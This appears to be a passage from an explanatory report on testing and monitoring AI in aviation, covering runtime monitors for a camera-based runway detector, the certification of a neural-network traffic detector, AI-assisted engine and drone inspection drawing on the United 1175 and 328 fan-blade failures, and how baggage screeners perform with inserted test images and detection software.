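The stated conditions also need enough detail to be useful. According to Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system works, and "operational design domain" for those of the AI component. The operational design domain needs more detail because engineers use it to choose training images and check that the images cover the expected conditions. "Daylight" may be clear enough for a pilot's manual, but engineers would need to specify how low the sun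 can be and from which direction it can shine into the camera.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues' version measures four properties of each image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of visible edges. Before the system enters service, engineers measure these properties in every training image, fit a curve to each set of values, and mark off the extremes, such as the outermost 1%. In flight, the monitor rejects any image with at least one property in an extreme range.

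This method rejects some ordinary images by design. If the engineers exclude the lowest 1% and the highest 1% of values for each of four independent properties, the monitor would reject about 8% of ordinary images.

The monitor also does not check what the image shows. An image of a runway with construction vehicles on it can have normal brightness and a normal number of edges. Because the monitor tests each property separately, it can miss an unusual combination of ordinary values. It can also reject images that the model would have processed correctly, since models often work on some unfamiliar inputs.

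### Watching the model's behaviour

An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the model itself is failing. Dario and colleagues used box abstraction, which examines the numbers inside the network just before it produces its output.

Engineers first run the trained model on its training images and save the model's internal numbers for every correct runway detection. They then group similar sets of numbers together. For each group, they record the lowest and highest value of each number, which together define a box. In flight, the monitor accepts a detection if its internal numbers fall inside one of the boxes and rejects it otherwise.

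A wrong detection can produce internal values that resemble those of a correct one. The method also has nothing to compare when the model detects no runway, so it needs a separate rule for those images. During landing, the monitor can treat a missing detection as a fault, because an aircraft inside the approach cone should always have a runway in view. A monitor for a system that looks for other aircraft can't use this rule, because an empty sky is normal.

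Other such monitors use the model's confidence score, disagreement among several models, or the consistency of the outputs, such as whether the detected runway has a plausible shape.

Researchers don't agree on what "model scope" means. Dario and colleagues define it as all the inputs on which the model is correct, which nobody can know in flight. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead defines an input as in scope if the network has internally represented the features its final stage uses to calculate an answer. If those features are absent, the monitor should discard the answer, even if the image looks normal and the model is confident. Under this definition, a lucky correct guess would be out of scope. The paper also classes checks for unusual outputs as out-of-distribution monitoring, whereas Dario and colleagues put them under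 model scope. An airline comparing two suppliers' monitors should therefore ask which signals each one measures, because the suppliers may use these terms differently.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used LARD, a public collection of runway images. Its training set has 12,212 synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio, and the researchers kept only the 7,868 (64%) that fell within the approach cone. They used 6,410 images of 22 runways to train the detector and 1,458 images of five other runways to tune it. They put all images of a runway in the same group because such images are so alike that splitting them would have inflated the results.

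The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small, older model that runs quickly on limited hardware. The researchers tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. They counted an answer as correct only if the predicted and true rectangles around the runway overlapped by at least 70% of their combined area, a stricter test than the usual 50%. If the model missed the runway or marked one in the wrong place, they counted the whole image as wrong.

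They reported three measures, each as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share with wrong outputs that the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share with wrong outputs that it accepted. Availability cost is the share with correct outputs that it rejected. The last column of this table is calculated from their results.

| Monitors used | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
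|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Conditions and images | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 21% |
| Conditions and behaviour | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| Images and behaviour | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 26% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

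Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard, the share of all images that the model got wrong and the monitors accepted, from about 20% to 10.5%. They did so largely by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have cut the hazard to about 12%. The model would have been wrong on about 20% of randomly rejected images, and the first two monitors barely beat that rate. Among the images that the three monitors accepted, the model was still wrong on 18%.

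Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. This is weak evidence because the gains from three random monitors would add up in much the same way. The conditions monitor, however, serves a different purpose, which is to keep the system within its stated limits even when the model is right.

The second experiment gives better evidence that the monitors detect different problems. The researchers damaged the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, and left the position data unchanged so that the conditions monitor could not help. These are four of the 15 cases, again as shares of all images.

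| Damage | Model wrong | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: good images rejected | Behaviour monitor: errors caught | Behaviour monitor: good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 67.9% | 3.9% | 11.4% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

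Under heavy noise, the image monitor rejected every image, which was sensible because the model was nearly always wrong. The behaviour monitor missed most of those errors. Dario and colleagues suggest that behaviour monitors are sensitive to whatever disturbs the model, and recommend filtering out unfamiliar images first.

The image monitor also rejected nearly all images with light noise or heavy fog, although the model was still right about 70% of the time. Rejecting foggy images is reasonable because the stated conditions exclude fog. Rejecting images with light noise is a bigger problem because an ageing camera could produce that noise, and the monitor might then disable the system on every flight. Neither monitor worked well on medium frosted-glass blur. Even together, they accepted errors on 27.5% of all images.

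The experiment used simple monitors, a small model and no real footage, so a commercial system could do much better. Dario and colleagues say the monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

Some aviation networks are easier to check than those that process camera images. The table of advice in ACAS X, for example, is too large to store easily on current avionics. Werner and colleagues describe proposals to compress it with neural networks, which introduce errors, and to add a "safety net" that keeps the advice correct. Engineers can compare the network with the original table before any flight, but they have no such table for everything a camera might see.

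### Trading safety against availability

Suppose a better model is wrong on only 1% of frames (single images from the video). Its monitor catches 90% of those errors but also rejects 5% of good frames. The share of frames that are wrong and accepted is:

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The share of frames that the monitor rejects is:

(0.01 × 0.90) + (0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0585, or almost 6%

In 10,000 frames, the monitor would catch 90 of the 100 errors but also reject 495 good frames, so about 85% of its rejections would be unnecessary. A stricter setting might catch 98% of errors and reject 20% of good frames. Only two errors would then get through, but the system would be unavailable for about 21% of frames.

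How seriously a rejection affects a flight depends on what the crew can do without the system. If the system only advises a pilot who can see the runway, losing it for a few seconds hardly matters. If it controls an automatic landing in the last few hundred feet, the aircraft may have to break off the approach, which burns more fuel and carries its own risk.

The effect of rejected frames also depends on their timing. At a rejection rate of almost 6%, the monitor would reject about 44 of the 750 frames in one approach. If these were scattered, the system could fill each tenth-of-a-second gap with its previous output, but if they were consecutive, the aircraft would fly more than 300 metres without guidance from the camera.

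### Errors that last for many frames

Designers might hope to remove the remaining errors by requiring several frames in a row to agree. Suppose the system acts only when three successive frames give the same answer. If each accepted frame had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only once in a billion times:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

But an aircraft at 145 knots moves only seven or eight metres between frames. Low sun, a smear on the lens or a taxiway that resembles a runway will still be there a tenth of a second later. If each wrong frame has a 90% chance of being followed by the same error, the result is:

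0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.00081, or about 1 in 1,200

That is 810,000 times as often. The monitor's mistakes persist for the same reason. If it misses glare in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. Checking that detections are consistent over time catches a runway that flickers or jumps, but not an error that stays in the same place.

This also affects how engineers should count errors. Ten thousand frames come from only about 13 approaches, so the ten wrong frames that the monitor accepted could all belong to one second of one landing. A more useful safety measure would be the share of landings with an undetected error lasting more than, say, half a second. Dario and colleagues scored each image separately, so their results don't show how many landings would have such an error or how long guidance would be lost.

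### The traffic detector awaiting certification

Daedalean, a Zurich company, has been seeking EASA and FAA approval for a system that uses cameras and a neural network to detect nearby aircraft. The aeroplane version is called PilotEye, and the helicopter version is called Ailumina Vista. AOPA, an American pilots' association, gives the example of a glider descending across a pilot's path without broadcasting its position. The system could detect the glider early enough for the pilot to turn calmly.

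The company's founder told TechRadar's *Daedalean* in 2023 that the system could recognise a Cessna three nautical miles away, but that it did not yet work well in all weather and light. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 120 knots would cover that distance in 45 seconds. If a monitor blanked the display for ten of those seconds, the pilot would lose a good part of the warning time. The monitor would also have to alert the pilot that the system had stopped detecting aircraft, or the pilot might think the blank display meant that none were nearby.

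Daedalean is seeking approval at level C, the middle of aviation's five design assurance levels, which set how rigorously a company must develop and test a system. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept machine learning at the two stricter levels, A and B. The FAA has started lower, at level D, where it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network for suggesting cruising altitudes meets the rules.

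The target date for the traffic detector has slipped repeatedly. Daedalean's roadmap shows an application in December 2021 and certification in 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025 as the expected date. By June 2025, regulators had completed two of four planned audits and certification was due by the end of the year, according to AIN's *situational intelligence certifiable ai empowering pilots* (2025). CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, as saying that an unnamed AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026.

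In January 2026, the defence company Destinus (2026) announced that it had bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. It said civil work would continue, but put Daedalean's former chief executive in charge of military programmes. Destinus called Daedalean's technology "certified" in the announcement without naming a certificate, and neither EASA nor Destinus appears to have announced approval of the traffic detector since. Dubois reports in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that a system warning of runway overruns might be certified before traffic detection.

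Soudain also said that continuous safety assessment would support the traffic detector in service. EASA has not published a plan for this assessment. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance asks for data to be recorded for monitoring safe use, for continuous safety assessment by the company seeking approval, and for investigating accidents.

A traffic detector will be difficult to assess in service. Auditors could compare its detections with the recorded positions of aircraft that broadcast them, but the detector is most valuable for finding aircraft that don't, and there may be no record of the ones it misses. The company could stage encounters with a glider carrying a position recorder, though probably too few to measure a low miss rate.

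Broadcast positions are not fully independent evidence either. Bas Gouverneur, then Daedalean's chief executive, told Scerri that the traffic detector already combined them with camera data. Auditors would have to score the camera's detections before the system merges them with the broadcast data.

### What to record for later audits

Keeping only the images that the monitor rejected would save storage, which is limited on an aircraft, but it would again introduce verification bias. In the earlier example, auditors would receive 585 of the 10,000 frames and find 90 model errors, all of which the monitor had caught. The ten errors it missed would be among the 9,415 discarded frames, so the monitor would appear to have caught every error.

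A better recorder would keep the model's output, the monitor's result, the software version and the aircraft's position for every frame, because these data take little space. It would also keep full video of every alarm and of a random sample of all approaches. Whole approaches are more useful than scattered frames because they show how long an error lasted.

Software can do much of the checking for a runway detector. Surveyors have measured the runway's position, so software can use the aircraft's position and attitude to calculate where the runway should appear in each image. It can then compare the calculated position with the model's output for every frame, including those the monitor accepted. Because the position data may itself be wrong, auditors should check the largest disagreements, and a random sample of the rest, against the video.

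If recorded flights show that undetected errors cluster when the sun is low and ahead of the aircraft, Daedalean can exclude those conditions at once and collect more images taken in them for the next version. It can load such updates periodically. When Scerri asked about using customers' recordings for improvements, Gouverneur said the company had not yet reached that stage.

Each update also affects the monitors. The boxes in Dario and colleagues' behaviour monitor describe one model's internal numbers, which retraining changes. Engineers would then have to rebuild the boxes and test them by replaying recorded flights, as with changes to TCAS.

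## AI in engine inspection and failure prediction

On 13 February 2018, a fan blade broke in the right engine of United Airlines flight 1175, a Boeing 777, about 120 miles from Honolulu. The engine lost most of its inlet and outer covers, and the aircraft shook violently, but the crew landed safely with all 378 people on board unhurt. Two earlier inspections had recorded signs of the crack that broke the blade, but both times an inspector mistook them for a flaw in the paint.

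Neither inspection used AI, but people who use AI inspection tools are in much the same position as those inspectors. The equipment shows a possible defect, and a person decides whether it is real.

### A correct signal, dismissed twice

The blade was hollow, so a crack could start on an inside wall, out of sight. Pratt & Whitney, the engine's manufacturer, looked for such cracks with thermal acoustic imaging. Sound energy makes the blade vibrate, which rubs the two sides of any crack together. The friction produces heat that a thermal camera detects on the blade's surface. A computer processes the images, and an inspector judges them on a screen.

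According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the failure, *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021), the 2010 inspection recorded a small indication where the crack began, and the 2015 inspection recorded a larger one in the same area. The 2015 record is marked "paint", meaning the coating technicians apply for the test. A coating flaw would be unlikely to reappear in the same spot, and larger, five years later, so comparing the two images might have exposed the mistake.

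Each of the two inspectors had about 40 hours of on-the-job training. Certification in ultrasonic inspection, a more established method, takes 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600 hours of practice. Pratt & Whitney still classed thermal acoustic imaging as a new technology after about ten years and more than 9,000 blades, so the method did not need a formal training programme. The company offered a course but kept both inspectors at work to clear a backlog.

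An engineer examined the blades that inspectors rejected, but the inspector who had judged the flight 1175 blade said he never learned whether the rejected blades were cracked. He therefore had little chance to learn which indications were harmless. Afternoon sun and workers coming in to cool off also caused false images in the inspection room. The NTSB blamed the failure on the lack of formal training and certification, and listed the lack of feedback as a contributing factor.

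Pratt & Whitney then reviewed the records of all 9,606 blades it had inspected. According to Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure*, it removed about 300 blades but left in service one that broke on United flight 328 near Denver in February 2021. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* explains that in 2016, software had identified two faint indications near the origin of the crack in that blade. The inspector called them "extraneous" and suspected camera noise or loose grit. The procedure required a second scan or a team review, but investigators found no record of either. The people who reviewed the images in 2018 accepted the first inspector's interpretation. Hiding that interpretation from them would have made the review a more independent check.

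### Measuring what an inspection can find

Probability of detection (POD) is the share of cracks of a given size that an inspection finds. It is the same as sensitivity, but engineers calculate it separately for each size because large cracks are easier to find. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of an online handbook on aircraft damage, describes two ways to measure it. Engineers can fit a curve across many crack sizes or test a single size.

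For a curve, inspectors examine specimens with cracks of known sizes, and engineers record each hit and miss. One common formula for the curve is:

probability of detection = 1 / (1 + (m/a)^k)

Here a is the crack size, m is the size that inspectors find half the time, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. If m is 1 mm and k is 4, inspectors find about 6% of 0.5 mm cracks, 50% of 1 mm cracks and 94% of 2 mm cracks. The curve reaches 90% at about 1.7 mm.

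The curve helps an airline decide how often to inspect. On the blade from flight 328, investigators found evidence that the crack had grown from 1.6 to 5.1 mm deep over about 3,150 flights. The rules at the time required an inspection every 6,500 flights, so all that growth could have happened between two inspections. Pratt & Whitney later introduced ultrasonic checks every 275 flights, which would give about eleven chances to find such a crack. Repeated checks help less if inspectors keep making the same mistake, as they did with the blade from flight 1175.

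The test at a single size is simpler. In a method described by NASA, an inspector examines 29 specimens with flaws of the target size. If the true detection rate were 90%, the chance of finding all 29 would be:

0.9^29 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7%

An inspector who finds all 29 flaws has shown, with 95% confidence, a detection rate above 90%, because an inspector with a rate of 90% or lower would find all 29 less than 5% of the time. The rule of three for clean audits uses the same reasoning. The test is hard to pass, since even an inspector who finds 95% of such flaws would find all 29 only about 23% of the time. If one miss is allowed, the inspector would need to find 45 flaws out of 46.

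The 29 flaws must also be different from one another because, as AFGROW points out, repeated inspections of one crack only give information about that crack. Developers of an AI tool must also keep images of the test cracks out of the training data.

### What 29 hits leave out

A tool that flagged every blade would score 29 out of 29, so false alarms need a separate test. NASA gives examples in which inspectors must show, with 95% confidence, that they wrongly flag less than 1% of sound specimens. By the same calculation, they would have to inspect 299 sound specimens with no false alarms.

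As with readback alerts, most flags can still be false when true cases are rare. Statistical Engineering's *False Positives* makes this point about inspection. If 30 blades in 10,000 were cracked, a tool that found 90% of cracks and wrongly flagged 1% of sound blades would flag 27 cracked blades and about 100 sound ones.

The test also covers only the type of damage in the specimens. Finding 29 fatigue cracks is no evidence that a tool can find burns, missing coating or dents from a bird strike. Software trained only on cracks may miss other damage that a person might notice even without having seen it before.

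A test result can also go out of date. A new probe, a dimmer lamp or a software update can change the detection rate, so the workshop would need to repeat at least part of the test after each change. Inspectors are also more likely to overlook cracks in daily work, where cracks are rare, than in a test, where they expect to find them.

The workshop needs to test the software and the inspector together. In 2016, the software detected the indications on the flight 328 blade, which would have counted as a hit in a test of the software alone, but the blade still went back into service.

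### AI tools for borescope images

A borescope is a thin probe with a camera that technicians insert into an engine to look for damage without taking it apart. They may then spend hours watching the video. Engine manufacturers now sell or use AI that picks out images for inspectors to examine or marks possible damage.

In February 2025, GE Aerospace (2025) began supplying a blade inspection tool for the LEAP engine, which powers narrowbody airliners, to more than a dozen of its workshops and customers. It had already used the tool on the larger GEnx engine for about three years. Technicians photograph the turbine blades, and the AI points them to the images to review. GE Aerospace's *AI Fact Sheet* claims this cuts inspection time from 3 hours to 1.5. The company also claims better accuracy, but its announcement gave no detection or false alarm rates. An auditor would want to check the images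 the AI did not select, since technicians may never look at them.

GE Aerospace and Waygate Technologies, a borescope maker, developed another tool for inspecting compressors. Alhart (2024), in *GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies to Deliver new AI-assisted Commercial Jet Engine Borescope*, reports that recall (sensitivity) rose by 33.6% and precision by 13.5% compared with an earlier model. These are the companies' own figures, given without starting values.

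The announcement also claims that false alerts fell by more than 13%, but that does not follow from the rise in precision. Suppose the old model found 60 of 100 defects and half its alerts were correct, so it also raised 60 false alarms. If both percentages are relative increases, the new model would find about 80 defects with a precision of about 57%, and would raise 61 false alarms. It would be better because it found more defects, but inspectors would have just as many false alarms to dismiss.

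In July 2026, Pratt & Whitney (2026) announced that it was acquiring Aiir Innovations, an Amsterdam company whose software analyses borescope video. Pratt & Whitney has applied the software to the V2500 airliner engine and completed pilot projects on two other engines, including the F135 fighter engine. It says the software has significantly reduced inspection times and that its classifications improve as it adapts to inspectors' feedback.

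That feedback is only as reliable as the inspectors' judgement. If software had learned from the records of the flight 1175 blade, the note "paint" would have trained it to dismiss a real crack. Results from further tests would be safer training labels. Pratt & Whitney did not say whether the software changes continuously, which would make it harder to audit, or only through tested updates.

Geekweek's *Pratt & Whitney rozwija wykorzystanie AI do przeglądu silników lotniczych* reports that people still make the final decision when Aiir's software is used. Norris (2026), in *Dance of the White Light Robots*, describes robots that scan turbine disks at a GE Aerospace workshop. An inspector then reviews the results on a screen and decides whether to accept, repair or reject the part. The inspector therefore remains answerable for a part that the software wrongly passed. Under Europe's draft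 rules, whether such a tool needs qualification could depend on how fully and independently the inspector verifies its output.

### AI for aircraft surfaces

Airlines also use drones to photograph the outside of aircraft, looking for dents, corrosion, loose fasteners and lightning damage. Delta Air Lines has FAA acceptance to inspect its fleet of about 990 aircraft this way, according to Airlines for America's *A4A/SAE NDT Innovation Award Honors Team for First FAA-Accepted Automatic Drone-Based Aircraft* (2025). The FAA accepted the drone as a way to take the pictures, and Delta's inspectors still examine the images for damage.

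Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution* reports that KLM, Austrian Airlines and LATAM also use drones. Mainblades, which supplies Delta, says users take 20 to 30 seconds to assess each photograph and hopes AI will cut this to less than ten. Going from 25 seconds to ten would cut the time needed to assess 800 photographs from about five and a half hours to just over two, but inspectors would have less time to notice anything the AI had not marked.

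Donecle, another drone company, wants to give AI a larger role. Its chief executive told Aviation Week that AI is better at finding small cracks and lightning strikes, while technicians are better at finding unexpected damage. In a later phase, AI might remove 500 "easy" pictures from a set of 1,000, leaving technicians to examine the rest. He did not expect fully qualified AI to complete inspection tasks until around 2028.

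To check the 500 removed pictures for unexpected damage, an airline could mix 50 of them, chosen at random, into each technician's review without saying which they were. If all 300 pictures checked this way across six aircraft were clean, that would suggest that fewer than 1% of the removed pictures show damage. There could still be up to five damaged areas per aircraft, so the airline would need many more checks before it relied on the filter.

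### What researchers have found

No one appears to have published an independent trial of the GE Aerospace, Waygate or Aiir tools. Academic studies give some idea of how such software can fail, although most test the researchers' own systems.

In *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested defect detectors on images of engine blades under changing conditions. They studied inspection during manufacturing, so their results may not apply to borescope images of worn blades. The scores below range from 0 to 100 and reflect both missed defects and false alarms. A detection counts as correct if its bounding box sufficiently overlaps the true one.

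| Test images | Best fixed detector | Detector that adapts during use |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 92.1 | 89.9 |
| Different background | 87.0 | 86.8 |
| Different viewpoint | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Different lighting | 76.6 | 82.0 |

In a separate test, the best fixed detector scored eight to ten points lower on blades from different production batches. A workshop could therefore lose accuracy without changing its software. Consistent pictures should reduce the problem. Aviation Week's *New AI-Guided Engine Borescope Inspection Tool* describes a GE Aerospace and Waygate system that shows inspectors on screen how to position each blade.

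The adaptive detector updates itself from new, unlabelled images, partly by treating its own confident detections as correct. When viewpoint and lighting changed together, the score of one earlier adaptive method fell from 84.8 to 24.5, while every fixed detector scored at least 59. Wang and colleagues' version performed much better, but they acknowledge that it cannot explicitly recover defects the detector misses when conditions change greatly. Continuous updating would also conflict with EASA's position that certified systems should not learn in service.

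Comparisons with human inspectors can be misleading too. In *J-DDL* (2025), a system for inspecting fighter aircraft recorded 87 surface defects in 28 minutes, while an experienced inspector found 31 in 3.1 hours. The higher count does not show that the system detects defects better, because some of the extra marks could be dirt or harmless scratches, and the system could have missed some of the inspector's 31. A fair comparison would match the two lists and have a third person examine every disagreement on the aircraft itself.

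Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne AI tools power safer, faster aerospace inspections* describes AI that highlights suspicious areas in ultrasonic scans, so inspectors do not have to review the whole scan. The developers confirmed its accuracy against scans that experts had reviewed. This measures agreement with the experts, so if both they and the AI missed a defect, the AI's result would count as correct.

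### When the removed part has no fault

AI can also look for signs of failure in data from engines in flight. GE Aerospace says it uses machine-learning models to help monitor its commercial engines around the clock. If temperatures or vibrations suggest that a part is wearing out, an airline can replace it before it fails. Replacing the part prevents the failure that would have confirmed the warning, just as acting on a forecast of crowded airspace prevents the crowding.

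The airline can still send the removed part to a workshop for a bench test, which runs it on test equipment. Sometimes the result is "no fault found". The warning may have been a false alarm, but the part may also have a fault that appears only when it is hot or vibrating, or the warning may have been right about the engine and mechanics replaced the wrong part.

Suppose an airline removes 100 fuel pumps after warnings, and bench tests find faults in 60. The precision of the warnings is then at least 60%, assuming the faults match the warnings. If the workshop retests the other 40 under heat and vibration and finds ten more faults, this minimum rises to 70%. The airline can track the remaining 30 by serial number. A pump that triggers another warning on a different aircraft probably has a real fault. If the first aircraft keeps producing warnings with its new pump, the problem is probably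 elsewhere.

Misses are easier to count in failure prediction than in inspection, because people usually notice when a pump fails without warning. But if mechanics replace a badly worn pump on schedule, nobody will know that the software should have raised a warning unless the workshop examines the pump.

### Opening parts to find the answer

In a teardown, technicians disassemble a part or cut it open, which can settle questions that a bench test cannot. They can also see how worn the part was, so engineers can compare the damage with the prediction even though the part never failed. But teardowns are expensive, and cutting destroys parts that may be sound, so workshops have to choose which ones to examine.

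Pratt & Whitney faced this choice after the flight 328 failure. By January 2023, its ultrasonic inspections had found indications in 102 fan blades. The company had cut up 15 of them and confirmed cracks in nine, or 60%. It had prioritized the blades most likely to be cracked, so the share among all 102 is probably lower. That share could range from 9%, if none of the other 87 were cracked, to 94%, if all of them were. Cutting up a random sample of the 87 would narrow the range.

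Blades without indications also need checking, since they may contain cracks that the inspection missed. Retired blades are the cheapest to cut up, although they may be more worn than those still flying. If technicians cut up 60 random blades that an AI tool had passed and found no cracks, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 5% for the share of passed blades that are cracked. In a fleet of 9,000 blades, hundreds could still be cracked.

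A workshop could get a more precise estimate by testing a much larger sample of blades with ultrasound and cutting up only some of them, including a few with no ultrasonic indication. The sample should include blades where the AI flagged damage but the inspector dismissed it, as happened with the software's indications on flight 328's blade. Both the inspectors who judged the blades and the engineers who train the software should see the results.

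## Inserted test images in X-ray baggage screening

Airports can't call bags back to see what their screeners missed, so many use a seeded test called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a prohibited item into the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reacts, and then reveals the test. The method belongs to aviation security rather than flight safety, but it is useful here because it continuously measures how well people find things they almost never see.

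### How a test image works

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe a common version of the system, which uses a library of prerecorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs. During a shift, the software selects one of these images and an X-ray image of a random passenger's bag, then sets the item's position and angle. It blends the two images, adjusting the item's colour and brightness to suit the objects that overlap it.

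If the screener flags the image, they see a message that it was a test. If they clear it, the software records a miss. The screener then has to judge the real bag without the inserted item. The tests give screeners regular feedback, which the inspector of the flight 1175 fan blade never had.

A screener's score is the hit rate, the share of test images they flag. It averaged 88% at the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to take extra training and pass an image test before they return to work.

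### What a hit rate leaves out

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to recognise targets from their willingness to report them. The theory assumes that each image arouses some degree of suspicion in the screener. Images with prohibited items arouse more on average, but some harmless images arouse more than some dangerous ones. The screener flags every image above a certain level of suspicion, called the decision threshold.

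Lowering the threshold raises the hit rate, but also the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless images that the screener flags. Researchers combine the two rates in a measure of ability called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. These three screeners are invented.

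| Screener | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2.6 |
| B | 80% | 4% | 2.6 |
| C | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |

B misses twice as many items as A but is just as good at telling dangerous images from harmless ones. B has a higher threshold for flagging a bag and may need only to flag more of them. C has the same threshold problem to a lesser degree but is also worse at recognising the items, so C needs practice with the images. An airport can't distinguish B from C by hit rate alone, but it can estimate the false alarm rate by counting flagged bags in which a search finds nothing. If it scores only hits, screeners can improve their results by flagging more bags, which lengthens the queue.

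### Why people miss rare items

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's group later repeated the experiment with realistic X-ray images of bags. People missed 20% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 46% when 2% did. Researchers call this increase in misses when targets are rare the prevalence effect.

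People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because their threshold for reporting one rises. They also raise fewer false alarms and look at fewer objects, according to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The threshold can also fall. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier quotes the abstract of an experiment in which false alarms rose when 98% of simulated bags contained a target. Some misses may be mistakes in giving the answer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep answering "nothing there" can get into the habit of answering too quickly.

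The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing slower answers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was adding short bursts of images with frequent targets and feedback. That remedy also increased false alarms.

Professional screeners also show the effect. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) tested recently trained US officers on five sets of X-rayed bags. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in the first three sets, common in the fourth and rare again in the fifth. The officers were better at finding the weapons in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

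This suggests that test images could improve detection as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea in four experiments in which students searched for letters. The students found more of the rare targets in ordinary trials when extra trials with known targets were mixed in. In the fourth experiment, the hit rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. Feedback improved results but was not essential, so the students seem to have improved mainly because targets felt less rare.

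Airports may see a smaller benefit. In these experiments, the added trials made up between a sixth and a quarter of all trials. In real screening, inserted images and covert tests together bring the share of bags with a threat to only about 2–4%. At 2%, people in the X-ray experiment missed 46% of the targets.

### Screeners working with a detector

Many scanners now also have software that marks possible explosives. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested how professional screeners respond to its mistakes. They analysed results from 99 screeners, who each judged 534 images with help from a simulated detector. The detector marked 48 of the 64 explosives, missed the other 16, and raised 32 false alarms.

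The screeners found between 90% and 93% of the explosives on average, depending on the group. Even if they accepted all 48 correct alarms, they must have found at least 60% of the explosives that the detector missed. This is more encouraging than the results from Skitka's students, who missed many of the events that their aid did not flag. One explanation is that only 48 of the detector's 80 alarms were correct, so the screeners had good reason not to depend on it.

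One group saw wrong alarms only on harmless bags. A second group saw them only on bags with a gun or knife in a different part of the image, and a third saw both kinds. The second and third groups' miss rate for knives was about 8 percentage points higher than the first group's. A detector for one kind of threat can therefore make people worse at finding another, and testing the detector alone would not reveal this.

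The detector's wrong alarms on harmless bags did not lead screeners to raise significantly more false alarms themselves. But every group had a detector, so the experiment can't show whether screeners would have done better without one. Prohibited items appeared in 24% of the images, and Huegli and colleagues expect misplaced alarms to do more harm in real work, where such items are much rarer.

They recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm for a further search, while screeners still examine all the images. EU rules already require a second screening method for these alarms, except on some equipment installed before July 2023.

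### Software that clears bags alone

Newer software also checks for other prohibited items and can replace the screener's first look. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires that, on scanners with explosives detection, either a screener views each image or approved software analyses it. A screener must still resolve the software's alarms. Under "image on alarm only", nobody views the images that the software clears.

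Suppose 100 bags in 100,000 contain a prohibited item, and the software flags 90 of them along with 5% of the harmless bags. Screeners then view 5,085 images instead of 100,000. Prohibited items appear in 1.8% of those images instead of 0.1%, which should make screeners more alert. But screeners don't see images of the ten bags with prohibited items that the software missed.

Suppose the software flags 90 of 100 prohibited items and misses ten. If screeners viewed every image, they might find five of the missed items but dismiss ten of the 90 correct alarms, so 15 items would get through. If they viewed only the flagged images and dismissed four correct alarms, 14 would get through. With slightly different numbers, viewing every image would be safer. An airport therefore has to measure both how often the software misses items and how often screeners dismiss its correct alarms.

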